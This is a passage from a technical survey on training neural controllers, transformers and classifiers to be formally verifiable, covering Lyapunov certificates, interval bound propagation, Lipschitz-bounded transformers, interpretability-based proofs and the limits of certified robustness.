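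The method was tested on two systems with two state variables each, using controllers with two hidden layers of 128 ReLUs. For an inverted pendulum, which the controller has to balance upright, the method needed two rounds and 176 seconds on a grid whose fineness was set by τ = 0.01. The other system needed a finer grid, with τ = 0.002, and took four rounds and 559 seconds. The grid has at least 2,100 points for the pendulum and 52,500 for the other system. With six state variables, even τ = 0.01 would require at least 15 billion points.

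### Training on boxes of states

A uniform grid wastes most of its points on easy regions. Training on individual counterexamples can produce a Lyapunov function V that falls everywhere but is slow to verify, because the verifier's bounds remain loose. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) addresses both problems by training on boxes of states. Its method, CT-BaB, computes an upper limit on how badly any state in a box can violate the Lyapunov condition, and trains the controller and V to lower it.

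Certified training for images bounds the loss on small perturbation sets, but for controllers the bounds have to cover the whole region of interest. A single bound for the entire region would be far too loose, so CT-BaB starts with a coarse grid of boxes and, after each pass through them, halves every box whose bound still allows a violation. It splits each box along the input that gives the lowest loss. For a drone moving in a vertical plane, the number of boxes grew from 46,336 to 29 million.

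Training could satisfy the condition trivially by making V so large that almost no state falls below the limit ρ. Shi and colleagues prevent this by adding a penalty when too few randomly chosen states fall below ρ. They also add a small loss term for violations found by projected gradient descent. After training, α,β-CROWN verifies the controller, starting from the boxes cut during training.

The table compares CT-BaB with counterexample training by Lujie Yang and colleagues (2024). Each cell gives the verification time, then the share of the region of interest proved stable, which is calculated from the volumes Shi and colleagues report.

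| System | State variables | Counterexample training | CT-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum, large torque | 2 | 33 s, 41% | 1.8 s, 88% |
| Vehicle following a path, large torque | 2 | 39 s, 51% | 3.0 s, 58% |
| Planar drone, full state known | 6 | 1.1 hours, 0.06% | 49 s, 1.0% |
| Planar drone, state estimated from sensors | 8 | 8.9 hours, 0.0007% | 0.8 hours, 0.11% |

In the last row, four of the eight variables describe the drone and four describe the errors in its state estimate. Shi and colleagues report a region of attraction 164 times larger for this system. In eight dimensions, that is only about 1.9 times wider in each direction, so the improvement is real but smaller than the factor of 164 suggests.

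Much of the speedup comes from reusing the training boxes. Without them, α,β-CROWN took 144 seconds on the drone with full state information and ran out of time after 12 hours on the drone with sensors. Training with CT-BaB was faster than with the older method for the pendulum and the path-following vehicle, but much slower for the two drones, at 1.5 and 2.0 hours instead of about 8 minutes. Training and verification together took 1.5 hours instead of 1.2 for the drone with full state information, and 2.8 hours instead of 9.0 for the drone with sensors.

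These controllers have only eight neurons in each hidden layer, and the proofs assume the equations of motion are known exactly. For the 2026 verification competition, the α,β-CROWN team replaced the drone's equations with a small ReLU network that approximates them, as Ladner and colleagues describe. This removes the sines and cosines, so verifiers only have to handle ReLUs. But a proof then applies to the approximation, and extending it to the original equations would require a bound on the approximation error.

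Several newer methods change the kind of system or the certificate. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) handles systems that move continuously rather than in steps. It first trains on states from inside and outside the current estimate of the region of attraction, then removes counterexamples. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses mixed-integer programmes to prove stability in a region and enlarges that region step by step. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2026) trains controllers for contraction, which means any two trajectories move closer together. Contraction also helps with moving targets, such as a path a vehicle has to follow.

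Built-in smoothness can reduce the number of boxes too. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses networks with a limited Lipschitz constant and derives limits on their second and third derivatives. If a verifier uses only the maximum slope, its error is proportional to the width of the box. If it also uses the slope at the centre and a limit on the curvature, the error is proportional to the square of the width, so halving the width divides the error by four. With these limits and a verifier designed for graphics processors, verification was much faster than with earlier methods. The six test systems were simulations, and verification time still grows rapidly with the number of state variables.

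### Penalising the size of the output set

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error to earn a high total reward. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) adds a penalty on how much the controller's action can vary when its measurements are slightly wrong. Each training step computes a set that contains the actions for all measurements within ε of the true state. The loss combines the usual objective at the centre of this set with a multiple of the logarithm of the set's width.

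They represent the sets as zonotopes, which consist of a centre and a list of directions in which points can vary. Zonotopes keep track of which quantities vary together. In the earlier example, if x varies between −1 and 1, a zonotope records that u = −0.7·x varies with it, which gives the exact range for the next x, −0.5 to 0.5, whereas plain intervals gave ±1.9. For ReLUs a zonotope is usually only approximate, and smaller sets lead to smaller errors.

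Wendl and colleagues measured verified performance, a guaranteed lower limit on the total reward, for networks with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons. Their controllers remained verifiable under perturbations up to nine times larger than was possible with standard training. Controllers from adversarial training did well under the attack they were trained against, but their guaranteed reward was no better than with standard training.

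The next table shows how long four tools took to verify controllers for a navigation task, in which a vehicle has to avoid an obstacle.

| Tool | Standard training | Set-based training |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 423 s | 2.0 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 130 s | 20.7 s |
| JuliaReach | Not verified | 4.5 s |
| NNV | Not verified | 1,903 s |

The set-based controller was easier to verify with all four tools. One would expect CORA to benefit most, because Wendl and colleagues also used it for training. The other three tools don't rely on zonotopes, so their results suggest that the controller itself had become simpler to analyse.

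On a simple drone task, computing sets only for the controller raised training time from 1.6 to 2.8 seconds per ten passes, and computing them for the reward-predicting network as well raised it to 7.9 seconds. Controller-only training gave the best guarantees for large perturbations, but the drone reached the goal more slowly, as one might expect when a penalty favours weaker reactions. Existing tools could not verify the controller for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, so Wendl and colleagues could only show that it withstood attacks better.

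### Smooth actions on a real drone

Smoothness has practical benefits even without a proof. Learned controllers often switch rapidly between very different actions, which wastes power and wears out motors. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Siddharth Mysore and colleagues, 2021) added two penalties to training, one for differences between successive actions and the other for differences between the actions at a state and at a random nearby state. On a real quadrotor drone, the smoother control reduced power consumption by almost 80%.

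Like the penalties for image classifiers, these are computed only at sampled points, so a grid proof would still need a separately proven limit on the controller's slope. The smoother controller will probably have a smaller limit, but the power savings alone don't prove this. A certificate also doesn't cover power use or wear, so a designer may want both kinds of training.

### What aviation authorities ask for

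The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) opened Proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper on AI, the latest version of its guidance on learned models, to comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, which Issue 02 did not address, and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent.

In Issue 02, EASA asks applicants to verify that a trained model is stable, meaning small changes to the input cause only small changes to the output, and that it is robust in adverse conditions. Finding acceptable ways to show this has been difficult. EASA's *MLEAP Project* (2023), slides on a research project, lists evidence for a model's generalisation and robustness first among the top three challenges.

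According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the new draft's opening chapters, EASA accepts that nobody can exhaustively verify a learned system and aims for limited, managed uncertainty instead. Applicants have to define an operational design domain, a precise description of the conditions that the model should handle.

Binding rules are still in preparation. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports plans for a second proposal in 2026 that would apply them to individual areas of aviation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the requirements as not tied to any particular technology, so they probably leave the choice of training method to the applicant.

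For a small controller, the training methods in this section could supply part of the evidence. If the operational design domain is a box of sensor readings, a proven Lipschitz constant for that box is direct evidence of the stability that EASA asks about. An exact verifier can also check properties like the one for ACAS Xu throughout the box. A Lyapunov certificate adds evidence about how the aircraft itself will behave, if the equations of motion are accurate enough.

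These methods would be much less useful for a network that finds the runway in camera images. Its domain includes every view of a runway in the permitted weather and light, and nobody knows how to describe those views as a set of pixel values. Local robustness proofs would cover only small changes to the test images. The applicant would need other evidence that those images represent what the camera will see in flight.

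## Can transformers and language models be trained to be verifiable?

The possible inputs to a language model, like those to a network that reads camera images, cannot be described as one small box of numbers. Most language models are also transformers, and few of the methods so far were designed for that architecture. Even tiny transformers proved hard to verify in the 2026 competition. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a list of numbers called an embedding.

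### Why attention has no Lipschitz constant

An attention layer lets each token draw information from the others. It scores each pair of tokens by taking the dot product of two vectors. Softmax then turns each token's scores into weights that add up to one, and the layer returns the weighted average of the tokens' value vectors. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that this operation has no global Lipschitz constant.

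The reason is clear in an example where the three tokens are the numbers 0, s and −s, and the score of a pair is their product. The first token's scores are all zero, so each weight is 1/3 and the output is 0. Raising the first token slightly shifts weight from −s to s, and the shift is faster when those two tokens are further apart. The slope of the output with respect to the first token, at 0, is (1 + 2s²)/3.

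| s | Slope |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 67 |
| 100 | 6,667 |

Because s can be as large as we like, the slope can be too. In practice there are only finitely many tokens, so the inputs are bounded, and *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that attention then has a finite Lipschitz constant. But Luo and colleagues explain that the known bounds grow with the size of the inputs and the length of the text, so designers would have to keep the values small at every layer.

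Kim and colleagues instead changed the score to minus the squared distance between the two tokens. Distant tokens then get almost no weight, and the slope in the example is about 1 at s = 10. They proved that a version of this design has a finite Lipschitz constant, however large the input values are. But their ℓ2 bound on that constant grows roughly like √N·log N for a text of N tokens, so going from 100 to 1,000 tokens makes it about five times larger.

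### Transformers with an enforced limit

Depth is the other difficulty, because transformers have skip connections, which add each block's input to its output. If a block has a Lipschitz constant of 1, this sum can have a constant of 2, so after 24 such blocks the upper bound on the Lipschitz constant is 2^24, or about 17 million.

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, replaced the sum of the input and the block's output with a weighted average of the two, which keeps the constant at 1 if the block's own constant is 1. They also scaled down the attention scores and removed the usual normalisation layers. After every training step, they limited how much each weight matrix could stretch its input. The table shows results for models with 145 million parameters trained on internet text. Accuracy is the share of next tokens that the model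 predicted correctly.

| Stretch allowed per matrix | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| 8 | 10^110 | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| 16 | 10^264 | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |
| No limit (ordinary baseline) | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |

Even the bound of 10 is too large to certify a change of one word. Newhouse and colleagues measure distance by the root mean square (RMS) of the changes in a token's numbers. Suppose the most probable next token scores 5 higher than the second most probable, which makes it about 150 times as probable. There are about 50,000 possible next tokens, and in the worst case the whole change in the scores falls on those top two. The guaranteed radius is then 5/(√2 × 10 × √50,000), or about 0.0016. Swapping a word for an unrelated one typically moves its embedding by about 1.4. With a bound of 10^264, the radius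 would be below 10^−265.

The model is probably much smoother than its Lipschitz bound of 10^264 suggests. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary baseline. As with other networks, the bound multiplies worst cases that may never occur together. A smaller transformer trained on Shakespeare predicted 60% of the text correctly with a bound below 2, so a small bound seems compatible with good predictions on an easier task.

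### Certificates for changed words

Small changes to every embedding are also the wrong perturbation set for text, because nobody can type a word whose embedding is 0.0016 away from that of "good". *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) allowed an attacker to replace every word with one of up to eight similar words. For IMDB, a set of film reviews that a model labels as positive or negative, this gives a median of 10^31 versions per review.

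Having the model treat similar words as identical does not avoid the problem, because chains of similar words can connect words with very different meanings. When Jia and colleagues merged all the words linked by such chains, 19,122 of 50,000 ended up in a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

They used interval bound propagation (IBP) instead. For each word, they drew the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all its permitted replacements. If three similar words have the embeddings (1.0, 0.2), (1.2, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.1), the box spans 0.8 to 1.2 in the first dimension and 0.1 to 0.5 in the second. The box also contains points that match no word, which makes the proof harder but keeps it valid. They also trained a layer that rearranges the embeddings so that similar words fit into tighter boxes. Without it, a convolutional network never exceeded 52.2%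 certified accuracy on the development set.

Attention needs new interval rules. The largest possible weight for a token comes from its own highest score and the lowest scores of the others. With two tokens whose scores lie between −1 and 1, each weight can be as high as 0.88. The true weights always add to one, but the intervals allow both to be 0.88 at once.

The next table shows results, in per cent, for a convolutional network on IMDB and a small attention model on SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. "Random rewording" means adding four randomly altered copies of each example to the training data.

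| Task | Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Ordinary | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| IMDB | Random rewording | 35.2 | 0.3 |
| IMDB | IBP | 75.0 | 74.2 |
| SNLI | Ordinary | 40.3 | 1.4 |
| SNLI | Random rewording | 70.8 | 1.4 |
| SNLI | IBP | 73.7 | 72.4 |

On IMDB, IBP training lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 81% but made the model much easier to check. Certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while attacking the same reviews took over three hours and could only give an upper limit on robust accuracy. On SNLI, training on randomly reworded sentences gives almost the same accuracy under attack as IBP training, but hardly anything can be proved about the resulting model with interval bounds. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applied IBP training to misspellings as well as synonyms.

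These were shallow models. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) tried IBP on BERT, a much deeper transformer, and got no usable result because the intervals grew exponentially with depth. The paper's own method, a form of smoothing, certified 76.45% on IMDB.

Smoothing can also cover inserted and deleted words, which a box around each word cannot. *AdaptDel* (2025) classifies many copies of a text, each with random words deleted, and certifies the majority answer against a limited number of insertions, deletions and substitutions. *CluCERT* (2025) certifies language models used as classifiers against a limited number of changed words. Brau and colleagues describe a Lipschitz alternative that measures the distance between texts in edits, so a single run of a specially designed classifier is enough to certify its answer against a given number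 of edits.

These certificates all apply to a single label for a whole text. A chatbot generates one token at a time and takes its own earlier output as input, so it has the same feedback problem as a controller, but with tens of thousands of possible tokens to choose from at each step. Jia and colleagues left open whether IBP could give useful bounds even for machine translation.

### Bounds that survive a long context

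Some newer language models, including state-space models such as Mamba, replace attention with a fixed-size memory that they update with each token. In *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) asked when interval bounds remain useful no matter how much text such a model has read.

In the simplest case, each number h in the memory follows

new h = a·h + u,

where a lies between 0 and 1 and u comes from the new token. If a = 0.9 and every u is uncertain by 0.1, the uncertainty in h approaches 1.0 and never exceeds it. This limit is also exact, because the errors really can all point the same way. Mamba has updates of this kind, as do real-valued versions of two other designs, S4D and minGRU. In all three, u depends on the text, and in Mamba and minGRU a does too, so intervals still lose some precision in computing these values.

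Interval bounds can be much looser for models that rotate their memory. One of Xie and Alanwar's examples multiplies a pair of numbers by a matrix that rotates it by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 15%. The true uncertainty stays below 5 times the uncertainty in one token. But the interval method encloses each rotated box in a larger upright box, so its bound grows by 20% per token and after 50 tokens is over 20,000 times the uncertainty in one token. Using discs instead of boxes removes this growth, because a rotated disc is still a disc.

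Xie and Alanwar tested small models, with two layers of width 64, on IMDB reviews preceded by up to 4,096 tokens of neutral text. For one kind of model, trained ordinarily, interval bounds overestimated the effect of tiny changes by factors of about 500 to 178,000. The factor depended little on the length of the text, but certified training reduced it to about 2.

But training on short texts can produce models that can't be verified on longer ones. In Mamba and minGRU, when a is close to 1, the memory also takes in new information slowly. With a = 0.9999, the uncertainty after 512 tokens is only 5% of what it will eventually be. Training on 512-token reviews can therefore reduce the IBP loss by slowing the memory down, even though the uncertainty still becomes large on longer texts. In Xie and Alanwar's first study, Mamba and minGRU models lost their certificates in the limit of infinite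 context for this reason.

They addressed this by adding to the training loss a bound that holds for any number of repetitions of a passage placed before the review. With this bound and a 512-token limit on how slow the memory could be, minGRU models reached 83.7% clean accuracy and 72.2% certified accuracy under synonym substitution, whatever the number of repetitions. Mamba also kept its certificates, but its clean accuracy fell below 78% in two of three training runs.

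This guarantee covers text of unlimited length, but not unlimited content. When Xie and Alanwar allowed any text made from a given set of tokens, they could certify most reviews if the set had one token and none if it had eight. The limit on memory also makes the task easier, because a model that retains nothing of old text can't be sensitive to changes in it. After 4,096 neutral tokens, the limited models retained no detectable trace of a review they had read.

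The study also adds to the evidence that a tighter bounding method does not always prove more about a network trained with plain IBP. CROWN-IBP certified fewer reviews than plain IBP on every IBP-trained Mamba, S4D and minGRU model, with 9% to 48% certified compared with 38.5% to 59%. However, CROWN-IBP is not always tighter. The study's version replaced each nonlinear step inside the network with a single pair of straight lines, while plain IBP used the exact range of each step.

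### Shortening a proof by understanding the model

Bounding methods work through a network layer by layer without using knowledge of what it has learned. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its answers, can supply this knowledge. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out how a small transformer solves its task, then used that understanding to prove a lower limit on its accuracy.

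The transformer has one attention layer, and its task is to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are only 64^4, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so running the model on all of them is also a proof, which Gross and colleagues could compare with shorter ones. Inspection showed that the model attends about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the next smaller one, and copies the number it attends to.

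Attention returns an average, so a mixture of smaller numbers cannot push the model further towards a wrong answer than the worst of them would alone. A proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers, namely the largest, the last and one other. A shorter proof also groups all numbers well below the largest, which get little attention, and makes a worst-case assumption about them. The table gives averages over 151 models trained from different random starting points.

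| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| At most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Small numbers grouped together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without the rearrangement below | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first and loses less than five percentage points. Unlike a local robustness certificate, it covers every possible input.

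The rearrangement in the last row deals with a familiar weakness of interval arithmetic. Suppose we want the minimum of y + (z − y), with y between 0 and 10 and z between 0 and 0.1. Minimising y and z − y separately gives −10. But z − y depends mostly on y, so we can move its average over z, which is 0.05 − y, into the first term. The two terms become 0.05 and z − 0.05, and their separate minima add up to 0, the true minimum. To choose what to move, we need to know which inputs affect each part of the model.

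Understanding the model was not enough to shorten every part of the proof. Each matrix in the attention layer is close to a very simple one. When Gross and colleagues replaced each matrix with its simple version and assumed that the resulting errors combined in the worst way, the error bound was orders of magnitude above the true error, which made the proof useless. They expect this to be a serious problem in deeper networks, where there may be no short explanation of why small errors don't build up.

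Training might reduce these leftovers. Among the 151 models, those whose attention followed the simple pattern more closely generally had higher proven accuracy with proofs of the same length. Gross and colleagues did not train for this property, but the comparison suggests that it could be done.

### Training for simple mechanisms

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models to have simple mechanisms. They wanted to make the models easier for people to understand, not to prove anything about them. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, until only about one weight in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. The models learned to predict Python code.

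For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest set of internal parts, called a circuit, that could still do the task. At the same overall prediction loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models. The circuit for closing a string with the correct quotation mark, single or double, has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects that a token is a quotation mark, another records which kind it is, and an attention layer copies that record to the end of the string.

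Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the earlier tokens. The researchers therefore predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close the wrong number of brackets. The prediction was correct, and long lists also caused this error in ordinary models of similar ability. A tester who knows the mechanism can therefore choose inputs that are likely to make the model fail.

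Sparse weights helped exact verifiers on image classifiers, and they should also help a bounding method, because the bound has to add up errors from fewer terms. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each uncertain by 0.01, with weights of 0.03 or −0.03. Interval bounds give an uncertainty of 0.3 in the neuron's sum. If only five weights remain, with the same sum of squares, each has a magnitude of about 0.42 and the uncertainty is 0.021, or 14 times smaller.

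Finding such a circuit is still far from proving how the model behaves. Gao and colleagues tested each circuit by fixing every other part of the model at its average value, and the circuit still did its task. A proof would have to cover the worst values those parts can take. In the quotation-mark example, the main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. A verifier would have to show that the other 32 cannot change the answer on any permitted input.

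Sparse models are also very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult. The same researchers have trained sparse models to imitate the internal values of an ordinary model, but a proof about the sparse model would apply to the ordinary one only if someone also proved a limit on how much the two differ. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. This may make it easier for researchers to analyse sparse models without choosing a task first.

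### What AI safety researchers hope to prove

People want proofs about advanced AI because they worry that a single rare failure could be catastrophic. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that good average performance is not enough, and considered three ways to improve the worst case: adversarial training, verification and looking inside the model. Adversarial training can always miss a failure. If each new failure takes twice as long to find as the last, some that developers had no time to find will eventually occur in use.

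Christiano saw two obstacles to verification: the complexity of the model and the lack of a specification, meaning a precise statement of what the model must do. Complexity seemed less hopeless if developers can train the model to be easy to verify and want to prove only an "easy" property, one that the model satisfies by a large margin. Results for image classifiers and controllers support this on a small scale, because a loose bound can succeed when the margin is large.

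*Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar programme at DeepMind to search for violations of a specification, train models to satisfy it, and then prove that they do. The search found failures in minutes that random testing would have taken days to find. It also showed that agents as good as people on average at navigating mazes could fail completely on some very simple ones.

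In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more ambitious programme called guaranteed safe AI, which Gross and colleagues cite as a reason to want compact proofs. In it, a world model describes how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn their world models as they act, together with a simpler symbolic version that a verifier can analyse.

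The controller proofs had this structure, with the equations of motion as the world model and "the drone approaches its target" as the specification. Those proofs handled systems with up to eight state variables. A world model for an AI system that writes software or advises people would have to describe computers and human behaviour, and nobody has equations for human behaviour.

### Properties that nobody can write down

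Many of the properties people most want from a language model have no formal statement. Proving that a model is honest, for example, would require a rule that determines whether any possible answer to any possible question is honest, and that rule would have to refer to what is true and to what the model in some sense believes. Local robustness can be stated formally because it requires only that an answer stay the same when the wording changes slightly, but a model that gives the same lie to every version of a question would satisfy it.

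A common proposal is to learn the specification. Kohli and colleagues accept that correct behaviour is often hard to state, and suggest building systems that start from partial human specifications and learn the rest from feedback. Christiano suggested using a slow but trusted model of a human overseer. This model would be too slow to consult on every answer, but a verifier could use it once to show that a faster model never does anything the overseer would call catastrophic. The guarantee would then depend on the model of the overseer, which people would need some other reason to trust. Christiano hoped to start with a narrow range of questions on which such trust is realistic and widen that range step by step.

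Computation is another difficulty. One critic of the proposal expected a worst-case guarantee to require far more calls to the model and the specification than training does, and even more in complicated environments. Christiano replied that this need not be true if the property is easy and the task is hard. The language results so far partly support both views. Synonym certificates for small classifiers take milliseconds, but a learned judge would be a large network, and the verifier would have to bound the judge and the model together.

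Christiano also considered avoiding the need for a full specification by having the overseer judge the larger set of cases that a bounding method covers. In Jia and colleagues' method, for example, that set includes points between words. An overseer can say whether a sentence is harmful, but it is unclear what a judgement about a point halfway between two words would mean. Christiano noted that the resulting guarantee would be statistical in a subtle sense rather than a certificate of the usual kind, and he thought none of these replies was enough alone.

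Another possible response is to prove narrower properties. Kohli and colleagues mention predictions that obey the laws of physics and limits that rule out catastrophic actions, both of which can sometimes be written as conditions on a network's outputs. A similar condition for an AI agent that uses a computer could be that it never deletes certain files. Such a rule does not cover honesty, and it may be easier to enforce with an ordinary program that blocks the command than with a proof about the model.

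Looking for harmful mechanisms inside a model does not require a complete list of bad outputs. Christiano argued that a model must use abilities developed in training to do harm competently, so the relevant mechanisms should be active on training data, where people can study them. Weight-sparse training would make them easier to study. But critics doubted that such inspection could ever provide a guarantee, because finding one harmful mechanism does not rule out others.

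## What can still go wrong in a model with a certificate?

Unlike honesty, local robustness has a formal statement that verifiers can prove, but such a proof covers less than the word "certified" may suggest.

### What a certified accuracy covers

A certified accuracy of 60% at ε = 2/255 on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images means that for 6,000 of them, the model's answer is correct and does not change if each input value moves by at most 2/255.

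For images outside the test set, 60% is only an estimate. If new images come from the same source, the estimate should be right to within about one percentage point. With a test set of 100 images, it would be right to within about ten points. The estimate is too high if the developers chose their settings using the test images.

The certified figure applies to one trained network rather than to a training method. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in the random seed, which sets the random choices made in training. All ten were about 99.4% accurate. At ε = 0.007, α,β-CROWN certified an average of 54.3% of 100 test images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between networks. Part of this spread comes from the choice of ε, because the average dropped from 81.6% at 0.006 to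 22.3% at 0.008. The networks also had ordinary training, which does nothing to control robustness. Certified training seems to give much more consistent results, since Kaulen and colleagues' repeated runs at 8/255 varied by only about half a point.

The proofs also don't cover changes larger than ε, and robustness can drop sharply just beyond it, as it did for Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network. Many harmless changes are very large in ℓ∞ distance. Moving a white digit on a black background by one pixel changes some pixels from 0 to 1, which is more than 120 times the limit of 2/255. Rotation, fog and a new camera angle have similar effects. If the image shows a new kind of object, none of the model's classes is correct.

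### Does robustness to small changes help with natural ones?

The proof doesn't cover natural changes, but the training might still help with them. *CTBench* tested this on MNIST-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to MNIST digits. Networks with certified training kept more of their clean accuracy than ordinarily trained networks on most corruptions, but failed on changes in brightness. They did better than adversarially trained networks on images reduced to their edges, and worse on images with an added stripe. Networks with higher certified accuracy were not reliably more robust to the corruptions.

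Contrast causes a similar problem on CIFAR-10. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) compared 6,466 network designs and found that those with higher accuracy under attack usually had higher accuracy under corruption, except when the corruption changed the contrast. Changes in brightness and contrast can alter pixels all over the image by far more than ε, which may be why robustness to small changes helps so little there.

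The benefit is harder to find on ImageNet. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) tested 55 models and reported a trade-off between adversarial and natural robustness within the same architecture. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 models, including on unaltered photographs. Models with higher ordinary accuracy usually do better on new photographs too, so the team measured each model's "effective robustness", which is how far its accuracy on new photographs exceeds what this trend predicts.

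Adversarially trained models had effective robustness on video. Their accuracy on the worst of several nearly identical frames exceeded what their ordinary accuracy predicted by an average of 6.7 points on one dataset and 4.9 on another. But adversarial training had lowered their ordinary accuracy so much that the adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, a standard network, were still 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate on those frames than the ordinary version. On newly collected photographs, most robustness methods gave no benefit. Only training on larger and more varied datasets helped repeatedly, and it did not help every model.

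*LAION-C* (2025) argues that older benchmarks no longer measure how models handle new corruptions, because models trained on images from the web have probably already seen the usual ones. On its six new corruptions, the best models matched or beat the best human observers. So for natural changes, broad training data has a much better record than training for robustness to small perturbations.

A certificate can hold for a prediction that relies on a misleading feature. *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness* (2024) used coloured MNIST digits, where the link between colour and digit differs between the training and test images. A smoothed classifier that relies on colour can be stable and still be wrong when the link changes. The smoothed classifier's accuracy and average certified radius both fell sharply on the test images. Part of the fall in radius comes from the fall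 in accuracy, because wrong answers count as a radius of zero.

### Certificates for other kinds of change

One natural response is to prove robustness to the changes that matter. Rotation is a good candidate because it depends only on the angle, even though it changes thousands of pixels. If the margin provably changes by at most 4 per degree and is at least 2 at a tested angle, that test covers half a degree on either side. Twenty such tests, one degree apart, cover every rotation from −10 to 10 degrees.

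Changes in weather and lighting have no simple formula, but a second neural network can learn to generate them. A verifier can then treat the generator and the classifier as one network, with the strength of the change as an input. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) tested this on 100 correctly classified images per type of change, with a 20-minute limit for each. For shear, which slants the image, the verifier certified 76 images at a strength of 0.1 but only 4 at 0.2.

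Those classifiers had ordinary training, so training on the generated changes might improve the result. The proof would still cover only images that the generator can produce, and someone would have to show that these include the real fog or slant.

### When a model is too smooth

A model can also be wrong because its answer stays the same when the correct answer changes. If a change turns a 3 into a 5, a model that is provably stable under that change must still answer 3. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) calls this excessive invariance and tests for it on MNIST.

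Their automated method searched for the training image of a different digit that most resembled the test digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then changed the test digit to look more like that image, altering each pixel by at most ε. One of the researchers also edited digits by hand under the same limit. At ε = 0.4, a black pixel can rise from 0 to 0.4 and a white one can fall from 1 to 0.6, which is enough to fade the original digit and draw a faint new one over it.

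Forty people then labelled a mixture of original and changed digits. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of them chose the same new digit.

| Method | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated | 21% | 37% |
| Edited by hand | 26% | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues tested a published network with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4 on the images for that ε. The network gave 96% of the automated images their original label but agreed with people on only 63% of them. It agreed with people on 12% of the hand-edited images. The certificate was mathematically valid, but it guaranteed the wrong answer for these images.

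Yang and colleagues found that MNIST images of different classes were at least 0.737 apart. That distance does not show that a model should be robust to every change of 0.3, because the nearest image that a person would label differently may not be in the dataset. In the experiment, people saw a new digit in about a quarter of the images changed by 0.3.

Choosing a smaller ε reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A change that alters what a person sees can be as small as meaningless noise, or smaller. If ε is small enough to exclude every meaningful change, the model may still be fooled by larger noise. A distance that always put images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would avoid this. But Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding one is as hard as solving the classification task, because it would let you classify every image correctly from one labelled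 example per class.

The usual limits for photographs, 2/255 and 8/255, are probably less affected. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, although Bartoldson and colleagues' results suggest that some images already become ambiguous at 8/255. On MNIST, however, even networks trained for ε below 0.1 disagreed with people on the altered digits more often than an ordinary network did.

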